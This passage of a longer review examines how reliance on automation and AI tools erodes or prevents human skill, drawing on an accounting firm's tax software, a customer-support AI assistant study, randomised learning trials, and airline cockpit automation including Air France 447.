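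The function may even have made matters worse. In the causal-loop model, explanations can increase attention if people read them, but they also increase reliance because people feel safer knowing an explanation is available. AccComp's accountants felt that reassurance but did not learn from the explanations.

Designers could instead display explanations automatically. In *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) tried this with 67 junior insolvency accountants, who decide what to do with failing companies. Over three days of training, the accountants worked through six cases with an expert system. Some saw explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them. The researchers also varied whether the screen listed the relevant facts alphabetically or grouped them the way experts do.

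Before and after the training, each trainee arranged 25 facts about a company by how closely they were related. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 for similarity to the experts' version and counted anything above 0.3 as strong agreement.

| Version of the system | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical layout, explanations on request | 0.197 | −0.015 |
| Alphabetical layout, automatic explanations | 0.248 | +0.018 |
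| Expert layout, explanations on request | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Expert layout, automatic explanations | 0.274 | +0.036 |

Automatic explanations seemed to help a little, but the effect was marginally significant (p = 0.10). The evidence for the expert layout was stronger (p = 0.01). Firms chose which session their staff attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. The test measured how trainees organised their knowledge, not whether they could handle a failing company alone.

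At AccComp, FAMSyst already put ready-made answers to the tax office's questions in its reports, where accountants could hardly miss them. Mary copied the text into her replies without thinking much about it. People can pass on an explanation as easily as a number, so employers would probably do better to make staff produce their own explanations from time to time.

FAMSyst's reliability is the main reason nobody bothered to check its work. Checking took time and almost never turned up a mistake. Sue insisted that there had been no danger, because the program worked. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called it "too perfect" in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025). A less reliable program would have made the accountants look up the rules now and then, and the tax office would have caught some of the mistakes.

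The accountants were largely right to trust the software's figures. Their complacency did the clients little harm while the program was running and became a serious problem only when managers removed it. Monitoring the software's accuracy more closely would not have revealed the danger. AccComp would have had to ask whether its staff could manage without the program, and it had no obvious reason to do so before 2015.

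### Technology dominance

Sue's reliance is more surprising than Amy's because Sue knew how to do the work. The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton had offered an explanation in 1998 with their theory of technology dominance. They wanted to understand why professional firms had almost completely abandoned the expert systems they had promoted a decade earlier, and how such systems affected their users.

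They argued that beginners tend to rely on a system because they know little, while experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, the system is familiar and its approach is much like their own. FAMSyst met all three conditions for Sue. The tax rules were difficult, she used the program for years, and it produced the form she would have had to fill in herself.

The theory also predicts that an expert who relies on an equally expert system should make better decisions, while a novice who relies on the same system risks making worse ones, because the novice can't tell when its advice is unreasonable. Over the years, users should lose skill or fail to develop it. The whole profession's knowledge should also grow more slowly, though Sutton and colleagues concede that this last prediction is very hard to test.

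Some evidence for the loss of skill comes from auditors, who check companies' accounts. In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) asked auditors from three large international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their usual software. The auditors had about six years' experience on average. Those whose firms used software with less built-in guidance listed more of the relevant risks.

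The software may not have caused this difference, because the firms could also have hired or trained people differently. An experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton comes closer to isolating the cause. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, one group of management accountants learned with a searchable knowledge system and another with printed materials. The first group did better while it had the system. Several weeks later, without any materials, it remembered less and did worse than the second group. This is evidence of never-skilling, since the participants were learning something new.

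The evidence is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on company-wide business software that found no deskilling, and other research in which people became more skilled with the system but lost knowledge of the task. In the next case, workers who used a customer-support assistant kept their skill during outages. The theory seems most plausible for software like FAMSyst, which does the whole task and leaves its users little to decide.

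### Relearning the work

After the errors came to light, the accountants taught themselves from tax rules, professional literature and FAMSyst's manual. They could still open old client records in an offline version of the program, and they used its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. Comparing these figures with their own calculations solved some of the simpler cases. Colleagues in other departments helped them interpret tax law.

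AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It also had them write manuals, and expected each team to share the knowledge instead of relying on the team leader for it. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. Mary said the process had become clearer and she no longer had to look things up all the time. Since there was still no test, nobody can say whether the accountants were as good as their predecessors had been before FAMSyst.

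The painful recovery doesn't show that AccComp was wrong to buy the program. For years FAMSyst had saved time and prevented errors, and John thought that the thin profits in outsourced accounting made automation unavoidable. Nobody has compared those benefits with the harm the disruption caused. AccComp later tried to automate the more repetitive parts of the work again.

The more avoidable mistake was removing FAMSyst without finding out what it did. AccComp could first have asked its accountants to prepare one client's year-end report by hand and compared it with the program's. The missing differences would probably have shown up within days, while the key user was still there to explain them.

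### Depending on a vendor

The expertise in FAMSyst came from its vendor, not from a retired AccComp accountant. The vendor had built the program around national tax law and improved it through work for many customers. This made AccComp's position safer than that of a factory relying on the rules of an engineer who has left. The vendor's specialists still understood the calculations and could repair the damage. Other people knew the subject too, and the national association said that every accountant should be able to manage depreciation. AccComp could therefore send its staff on a course, while no course exists on the faults of one factory's old cookers.

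Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a vendor gains bargaining power when its customer's staff can no longer do the work. The customer will put up with higher prices or worse service as long as leaving would be worse, partly because its staff would have to relearn the job. Leaving becomes harder as their skills fade, even if the contract never changes.

There is no sign that FAMSyst's vendor took advantage of AccComp's dependence. AccComp's managers did not know how dependent they were, so they dropped the software without considering the consequences and then had to pay the same vendor for help. A firm that wants to be able to leave a vendor needs at least a few people who can do the work without the software. It should also make sure it can still read its old records and calculations after the contract ends, since AccComp's accountants used their old ones to relearn part of their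 job.

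## A support assistant that learned from a firm's best agents

The accountants at AccComp struggled once they lost their software, but some customer-support agents seem to have learned from theirs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. About a third of the agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it.

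The expertise in this software came from colleagues who were still in their jobs, not from retired workers. But the employer had a similar problem. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, taking what they have learned with them.

### How the assistant picked up the best agents' habits

An outside vendor built the assistant on one of OpenAI's GPT language models and trained the model further on past chats, each labelled with its length and whether the agent had solved the problem. The vendor also flagged chats by agents the employer considered top performers, so the model would favour replies like theirs. A final round of training favoured replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right technical document.

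The best agents often ask more questions before they diagnose a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from working on the wrong one. A model can learn habits like this from their chats.

During a chat, the assistant showed the agent suggested replies and links to the company's documents, and the agent decided what to send. On average, agents used 38% of the suggestions, either copying them or typing something very similar. The assistant offered nothing when it had too little training data for a situation, and 30–40% of chats normally had no suggestions.

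### Who gained

The company started in August 2020 with a pilot of about 50 agents and randomly chose roughly half of them to get the assistant. Most of the wider rollout took place over the following autumn and winter. Only two trainers ran the three-hour introductory sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once, so colleagues in the same office started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with how it changed over the same months for agents without it. The researchers had records of 3 million chats.

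The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about two. Chats became nearly four minutes shorter, with no significant change in the share of problems solved or in customer satisfaction. Managers decided who went to training first, which could have biased the comparison, but agents the company had picked at random for the pilot made similar gains.

Almost all the benefit went to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Agents who had the assistant from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The weakest and strongest agents also began to word their chats more alike, as one would expect if the assistant was passing on the strongest agents' practice.

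The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model's training data contained few examples of the rarest ones. This fits the expectation that a model trained on records will be less useful for very unusual cases, but the drop was small.

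The best agents got slightly worse at solving problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found a similar pattern. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top agents were accepting adequate suggestions instead of working out better replies. Top agents' use of suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, though they gained so little. The vendor kept training the model on these agents' chats, so later versions could have fewer good new replies to learn from. There was no sign of this during the study, since agents who started with a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

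### When the assistant broke down

Agents with the assistant might have been faster because they had learned from it, or only because they were accepting its suggestions. To separate these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when technical faults at the vendor stopped the suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without suggestions rose to almost 100%.

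The researchers measured how long each chat took, because they had data on solved problems only by the month.

| Chats after the agent got the assistant | Length compared with before |
|---|---|
| Assistant working | 10–15% shorter, almost from the start |
| Outage, one month after starting | Not much shorter |
| Outage, three months after starting | Clearly shorter |
| Outage, agents who had followed the most advice in their first month | Much shorter, and soon after starting |
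| Outage, agents who had followed the least | No shorter, even after long use |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as learning. Without the suggestions, agents who had tried the assistant's advice worked faster the longer they had used it. If they had merely relied on the suggestions, they would have returned to their old speed, or fallen below it if their skills had eroded. An agent who sends a suggested question sees how the customer responds and can ask it again next time without a prompt. Agents had much less coaching before the assistant, when managers reviewed a few chats a week and often just told them to be quicker.

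### How far the outages support that reading

Agents probably had the assistant's help in some of the chats counted as outage chats, because an outage did not always affect every agent and a short one could begin or end in the middle of a 40-minute chat. If such chats explained the result, agents would also have been faster during outages in their first month, as they were when the assistant was working. They weren't, so this is probably a minor problem.

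The size of the effect is harder to trust. Across all outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before adoption, a bigger improvement than when the assistant was working. There is no obvious reason why losing a useful tool would make agents faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so customers may have had easier problems then. The gain's growth with experience is better evidence of learning than the size of the gain.

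Even a short outage could reveal a loss of skill, because an agent who had lost it would have been slow from the first chat. A bigger limitation than the short outages is that the agents had used the assistant only briefly. The researchers had few observations beyond five months, while AccComp's accountants had relied on their software for seven years.

No one assigned agents to follow the advice, so those who followed it may have been keener or quicker learners who might have improved more than their colleagues anyway. The company could have tested this by switching the assistant off for randomly chosen agents during one shift a month. It would have needed to record both how long they took and whether they solved the customer's problem, because a short chat isn't necessarily a good one.

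The outage analysis compares agents with their own earlier work, so it can't include those who had the assistant from the beginning. About 300 of the 1,636 agents who used it have no recorded chats from before they got it. The results are evidence against skill erosion over a few months, but not against never-skilling. The researchers also did not report outage results separately for the top agents, who had the most skill to lose.

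The work probably made learning easier. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, so agents met the same problems repeatedly. They read each suggestion, chose whether to use it and saw the customer's reaction within minutes. By contrast, the software at AccComp produced a finished tax report, and an accountant might wait months to hear from the tax office. A support assistant that sent replies itself would be much more like the accounting software, so the outage results would be a poor guide to its effects.

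### Experiments that take the tool away

Randomised experiments can test what the outages could not, by comparing people who learned the same thing with and without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions.

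| Group | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher than the textbook group | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

Both AI groups scored far higher in practice than the textbook group, but those scores would have misled a teacher about how much the pupils were learning. Pupils with GPT Base had used it as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and did worse alone. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm. But Fan (2026) cautions in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that this result only suggests, and does not prove, that better design can protect learning, since a small deficit might have gone undetected.

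Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI chat assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked. The others had web search and documentation. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

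The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the gap was largest on debugging, the skill people need most to catch mistakes in AI-written code. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the study, describes them as mostly junior. Experienced people can evidently fail to learn something new when a tool does it for them.

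Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How developers used the AI | Average quiz score | Time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 39% | 19.5 min |
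| Began by asking a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix their errors | 24% | 31 min |

The evidence that workers can avoid the harm by asking for explanations is weak, because the developers chose how to use the tool and dividing 26 people among six groups leaves about four in each. The more curious developers may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the trial identifies the average effect of AI on later unaided performance, while the comparison of usage patterns is only descriptive. An experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has a similar weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked, but people who found the puzzles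 hard were probably more likely to ask.

The results of other trials that Fan reviews vary widely. In one with 120 students, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 students, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The students who gained had mainly asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The trials do not support a general rule that learning with AI makes people worse at working alone.

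The closest comparison with customer support is a trial in which 968 adults practised empathetic communication. They wrote the replies themselves, and an AI assessed them and gave guidance. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. This design looks promising for an employer who wants staff to learn from a support assistant. New agents could draft a reply before they see the suggested one, though this would be slower at first, and managers who reward short chats might not tolerate that.

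Feedback can also leave too much to the learner. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those given only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those whom the AI told what to change. Combining the two worked best. Novices seem to need some direct instruction as well as questions.

Surveys that ask people how confident they feel are much weaker evidence than any of these trials. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff in each of three rounds, with no control group. On its hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, and participants' belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. People who misjudge a single answer by that much are unlikely to notice a slow decline in their own skill.

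### Will there be another generation of experts?

*Borrowed expertise* (2026), a university professor's essay for the Washington think tank Brookings, extends the concern from individual workers to the whole economy. It argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed and can tell when a confident answer is wrong. They learned by working through cases on their own, making mistakes and being corrected. A junior analyst who lets AI write most of a memo may hand in the same memo as one who writes it alone, so the employer sees the higher output but not the lost practice.

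The essay adds that firms are hiring fewer juniors, because AI can do the routine work that used to train them. This saves each firm money, but if they all do it, none will be able to recruit experienced people from the others. On this view, today's experts will have retired in about 20 years without enough successors, and part of the current boom will turn out to have come from not training those successors.

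The customer-support study fits this argument poorly, because novices gained the most and experts gained almost nothing. Brookings replies that support work is mostly finding answers that already exist, and that judgement matters more in other jobs. It cites an experiment in which management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task that the AI could not solve, because they followed its wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show that people who train with AI will miss more of them than their predecessors did.

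The study supports a narrower version of the argument. The assistant's expertise came from top agents who had learned the job without it, and its makers still needed such people for good new replies. If every future agent starts with the assistant, the vendor will train later versions largely on replies that earlier versions suggested. Whether that matters depends on how often the product changes and whether the model can produce good replies to new problems by itself.

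The hiring evidence is also open to dispute. Brookings cites a study of American payroll records that found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to other workers. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, lists other possible causes, including higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and the spread of remote work. It also cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out. Brookings cites a second study that offers stronger evidence that AI is the cause, because it compares firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. The adopters cut junior hiring sharply relative to the others, though they may have differed in other ways.

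The most serious objection to the Brookings argument is that AI could teach juniors better than busy senior colleagues do. Brookings accepts that this is possible but replies that students ask for answers and would abandon a tool that gave only hints. That reply rests mainly on the author's experience with their own students. The trials show that AI can help people learn, but not that ordinary products do. Several companies already offer a "learning mode", but Fan found no published evaluation of whether any of these modes improves learning.

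Fan argues that existing data cannot settle the matter, because AI companies see how people use their products but not what they can do alone. She proposes linking usage records, with consent, to unaided tests before and after a period of use, including later tests on unfamiliar problems. Researchers would also randomly assign some people to get answers and others to get hints or feedback. She expects everyday use to have smaller effects than those in the trials, so the study would need thousands of participants.

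The most useful workplace study would compare equally experienced people who trained before and after their firm adopted AI. Both groups would handle unfamiliar cases alone and check AI answers that contained planted mistakes. If those who trained with AI did just as well, the claim that AI prevents juniors from developing judgement would look weak. Experts could still become scarce if firms trained too few people, so researchers would also need to follow junior hiring and promotions for a decade or more.

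The support company could run a small version much sooner. It could switch the assistant off for a few shifts for agents who had it from their first day, and compare their work with that of agents of the same tenure who had never used it. The company considers anyone with more than six months in the job "very experienced", so it could have a first answer within a year, at least for work as repetitive as customer support.

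## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have flown with autopilots and computers for decades, whereas the customer-support agents had used their assistant for only a few months before outages showed how they worked without it. When cockpit systems fail, flight recorders preserve what the crew did next. Aircraft manufacturers designed this software, so unlike the Cooker Advisor, it doesn't contain the knowledge of one retiring expert. It took over some of the pilots' work and eventually replaced flight engineers.

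### The flight engineer's work

In older airliners such as the Boeing 727, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots at a panel of gauges and switches. The engineer monitored the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure, and dealt with faults. In later aircraft, a warning computer monitors these systems, displays a message when one fails and, for many faults, lists what the crew should do. Boeing calls its version EICAS and Airbus calls its version ECAM. The pilots still have to decide whether the messages make sense, which used to be partly the engineer's job.

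American pilots' unions resisted the move from three-person to two-person cockpit crews for years. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines had to fly its Boeing 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, although Boeing had designed the aircraft for two. The dispute reached its peak over the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9 that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) mentions a deal with the Air Line Pilots Association that averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force on crew size.

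McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, the three members of a presidential task force, had 120 days for their work. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) records the arguments on both sides about whether airliners needed a third crew member. The Air Line Pilots Association and the flight engineers' association said that a third person relieved the pilots when work increased unexpectedly and helped spot other aircraft. They thought automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and objected that the DC-9-80's manufacturer had timed the crew's physical tasks but had not measured mental effort.

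Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the flight engineer, the third person in the cockpit, with too little to do, and that a bored colleague distracts the pilots. Boeing argued that automatic systems in its coming 757 and 767 would monitor the aircraft more reliably and accurately than a person could. The unions answered that much of the engineer's work would simply move to the pilots, who would no longer have some of the information continuously in view.

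McLucas and colleagues concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. They accepted that the workload tests had missed mental effort, but found no better method that experts generally agreed on. The evidence on how much a third person noticed was mixed. In one set of accident investigations, the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of 12 approaches. But in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first.

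The task force also compared accident records.

| Accidents on US passenger jets, 1971–80 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour. Departures are probably the fairer basis for comparison because most accidents happen near airports.

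McLucas and colleagues judged that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe", a slightly stronger claim than these figures support. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With numbers that small, the true accident rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been from half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The two groups also flew different aircraft on different routes. Still, two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures, enough to rule out a very large increase in danger.

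### Why people stop checking

Without an engineer, the pilots have to notice when the automation misses something, usually while doing other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people do this. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

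After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of the faults it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Evidently they could see the faults, but they stopped checking the gauges often enough when they had other work and the automation behaved predictably.

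The automation in this experiment failed much more often than airliner systems do. Pilots can go for years without a serious failure, so they have even less reason to keep checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that experts as well as beginners become complacent. It concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

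Giving the task back to the person for a while seems to help. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, discussed adaptive automation, which is meant to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a simple version, with volunteers doing much the same tasks over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some volunteers then took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before handing it back. For the rest of the experiment, they caught more failures than those who had never taken over.

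This result supports Bainbridge's advice about regular periods of manual control, though she meant them to preserve skill as well as attention, and skill could not have eroded much in 90 minutes. The experiment also doesn't show how often a pilot would have to take over for the benefit to last through a ten-hour flight.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what happened, using data from recorders that searchers recovered from the Atlantic seabed 23 months after the crash.

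The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet and the captain had gone to rest. A 32-year-old co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours was at the controls, beside another co-pilot with 6,547 hours. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

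A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, even though the aircraft may already be falling.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot announced that they had lost the speeds |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up |
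| Just over 1 min | The aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 ft |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returned; the aircraft was soon falling at 10,000 ft a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. If the crew had kept the aircraft roughly level with sensible thrust, the correct readings would probably have returned soon. The second co-pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

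The problem was hard to recognise from the cockpit messages and alarms. ECAM, the warning computer, displayed many consequences of the fault, but no message indicated that the airspeed measurements disagreed. The second co-pilot spent valuable time reading the messages aloud. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. A flight engineer would have had the same faulty readings, so nobody can say whether a third person at the controls would have saved the flight.

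The flight director, which displays crossbars showing a pilot where to point the nose, may have misled the pilot flying. The crossbars vanished and reappeared several times, and at times they indicated that he should pull up. BEA thought he had probably followed them, which would be a case of automation bias, since he was also hearing a stall warning. But the recorders did not store the crossbars' positions, so investigators had to reconstruct them.

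Later, the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

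He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The BEA says this belief is common among pilots of this kind of aircraft. The computers do prevent a stall in normal operation, but a pilot who relies on this protection must notice at once when it is gone, and the displays made that difficult.

### What the investigators found about skill

Later writers often cite this accident as evidence of deskilling. For example, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, names it as one of two prominent disasters that indicate a lack of manual flying skill. The pilot flying handled the aircraft badly, but the BEA did not show that he had once been able to do better, as skill erosion would require.

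The investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Both had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the months before the accident, but not at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. This part of the case is better described as never-skilling than as deskilling, because airline pilots almost never fly by hand in cruise and most never acquire the skill.

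BEA also had some evidence of a wider decline. An internal Air France safety review, carried out after several incidents and accidents, found that the flying abilities of long-haul pilots and of pilots trained from scratch were sometimes poor. It also noted a loss of "good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". The criticism deserves some weight because it came from the airline itself, but the investigators' account of the review includes no test results.

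Crews on earlier flights had also lost their airspeed readings, failed to apply the procedure and tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false, though they kept the aircraft under control. Their behaviour suggests that the training and warnings were inadequate for pilots in general, regardless of any failings particular to the three men on flight 447.

The crew noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected and took over, but they could not work out what was wrong or fly the aircraft properly while they tried. Complacency therefore explains little of what happened after the disconnection. BEA recommended regular training in recognising stalls and recovering from them by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, which would have given the crew direct evidence of the stall.

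### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

Simulator tests show whether other pilots have the same difficulties as a crew in an accident. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which a crew gives up a landing and climbs away. The researchers gradually took away the automation.

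The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. On the approach without autopilot or flight director, one of the 16 strayed completely off the beam that guides the aircraft towards the runway, and two strayed off the beam that guides its descent. They had more trouble in the busy missed approach, where they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with all these systems off, so their hand-flying held up well with little practice.

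The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and sets up each step.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
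| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the sequence without any of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots knew how to work the radio equipment but lost track of where they were or what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this was "flat-out intellectual work".

Next, the researchers switched off the EICAS warnings and made instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In the test most like Air France 447, all the airspeed displays became inaccurate at the same time. Fifteen pilots followed the bad readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five also added thrust. Half the pilots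 had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had 4 to 13.

Casner and colleagues think pilots lose these thinking skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they did the navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76).

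A simpler possible explanation for the correlations is that inattentive pilots make more mistakes during the test, even if their skills haven't declined. The study included only 16 pilots and no earlier tests of the same people, so it can't show which explanation is right. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed, which doesn't fit well with the view that practice protects the skill. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

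Thinking skills also faded faster in a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. People learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. They kept most of their control of the aircraft but forgot many of the procedures. The comparison is loose, because airline pilots don't stop flying.

The co-pilot in the NASA tests worked for the researchers and gave no advice, so a real crew would have caught some of the errors. A pilot who can't navigate by radio beacon has lost a skill that airlines now seldom need. The failure to check a second altimeter is more worrying, because pilots may need to check one on any flight.

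### Recent practice or long experience?

In 2014, Haslbeck and colleagues reported a test of 57 Airbus pilots from one European airline that measured hand-flying more finely and found bigger problems. The airline assigned almost all of them to the experiment instead of asking for volunteers, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Near the end of a simulated night flight, the researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilots had to land by hand.

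| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings flown in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Pilots who exceeded the licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains had more than four times the first officers' experience and did markedly worse. But they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. Any of these differences could have contributed.

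Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew the approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. Age and rank are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but aircraft size might, because long-haul pilots fly larger aircraft.

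These findings can be reconciled with NASA's because Casner's team recorded an error on the approach beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's team measured much smaller deviations. A pilot can lose precision and still be able to land. However, some of the captains were more than a little rusty, flying inaccurately enough to fail a licensing test.

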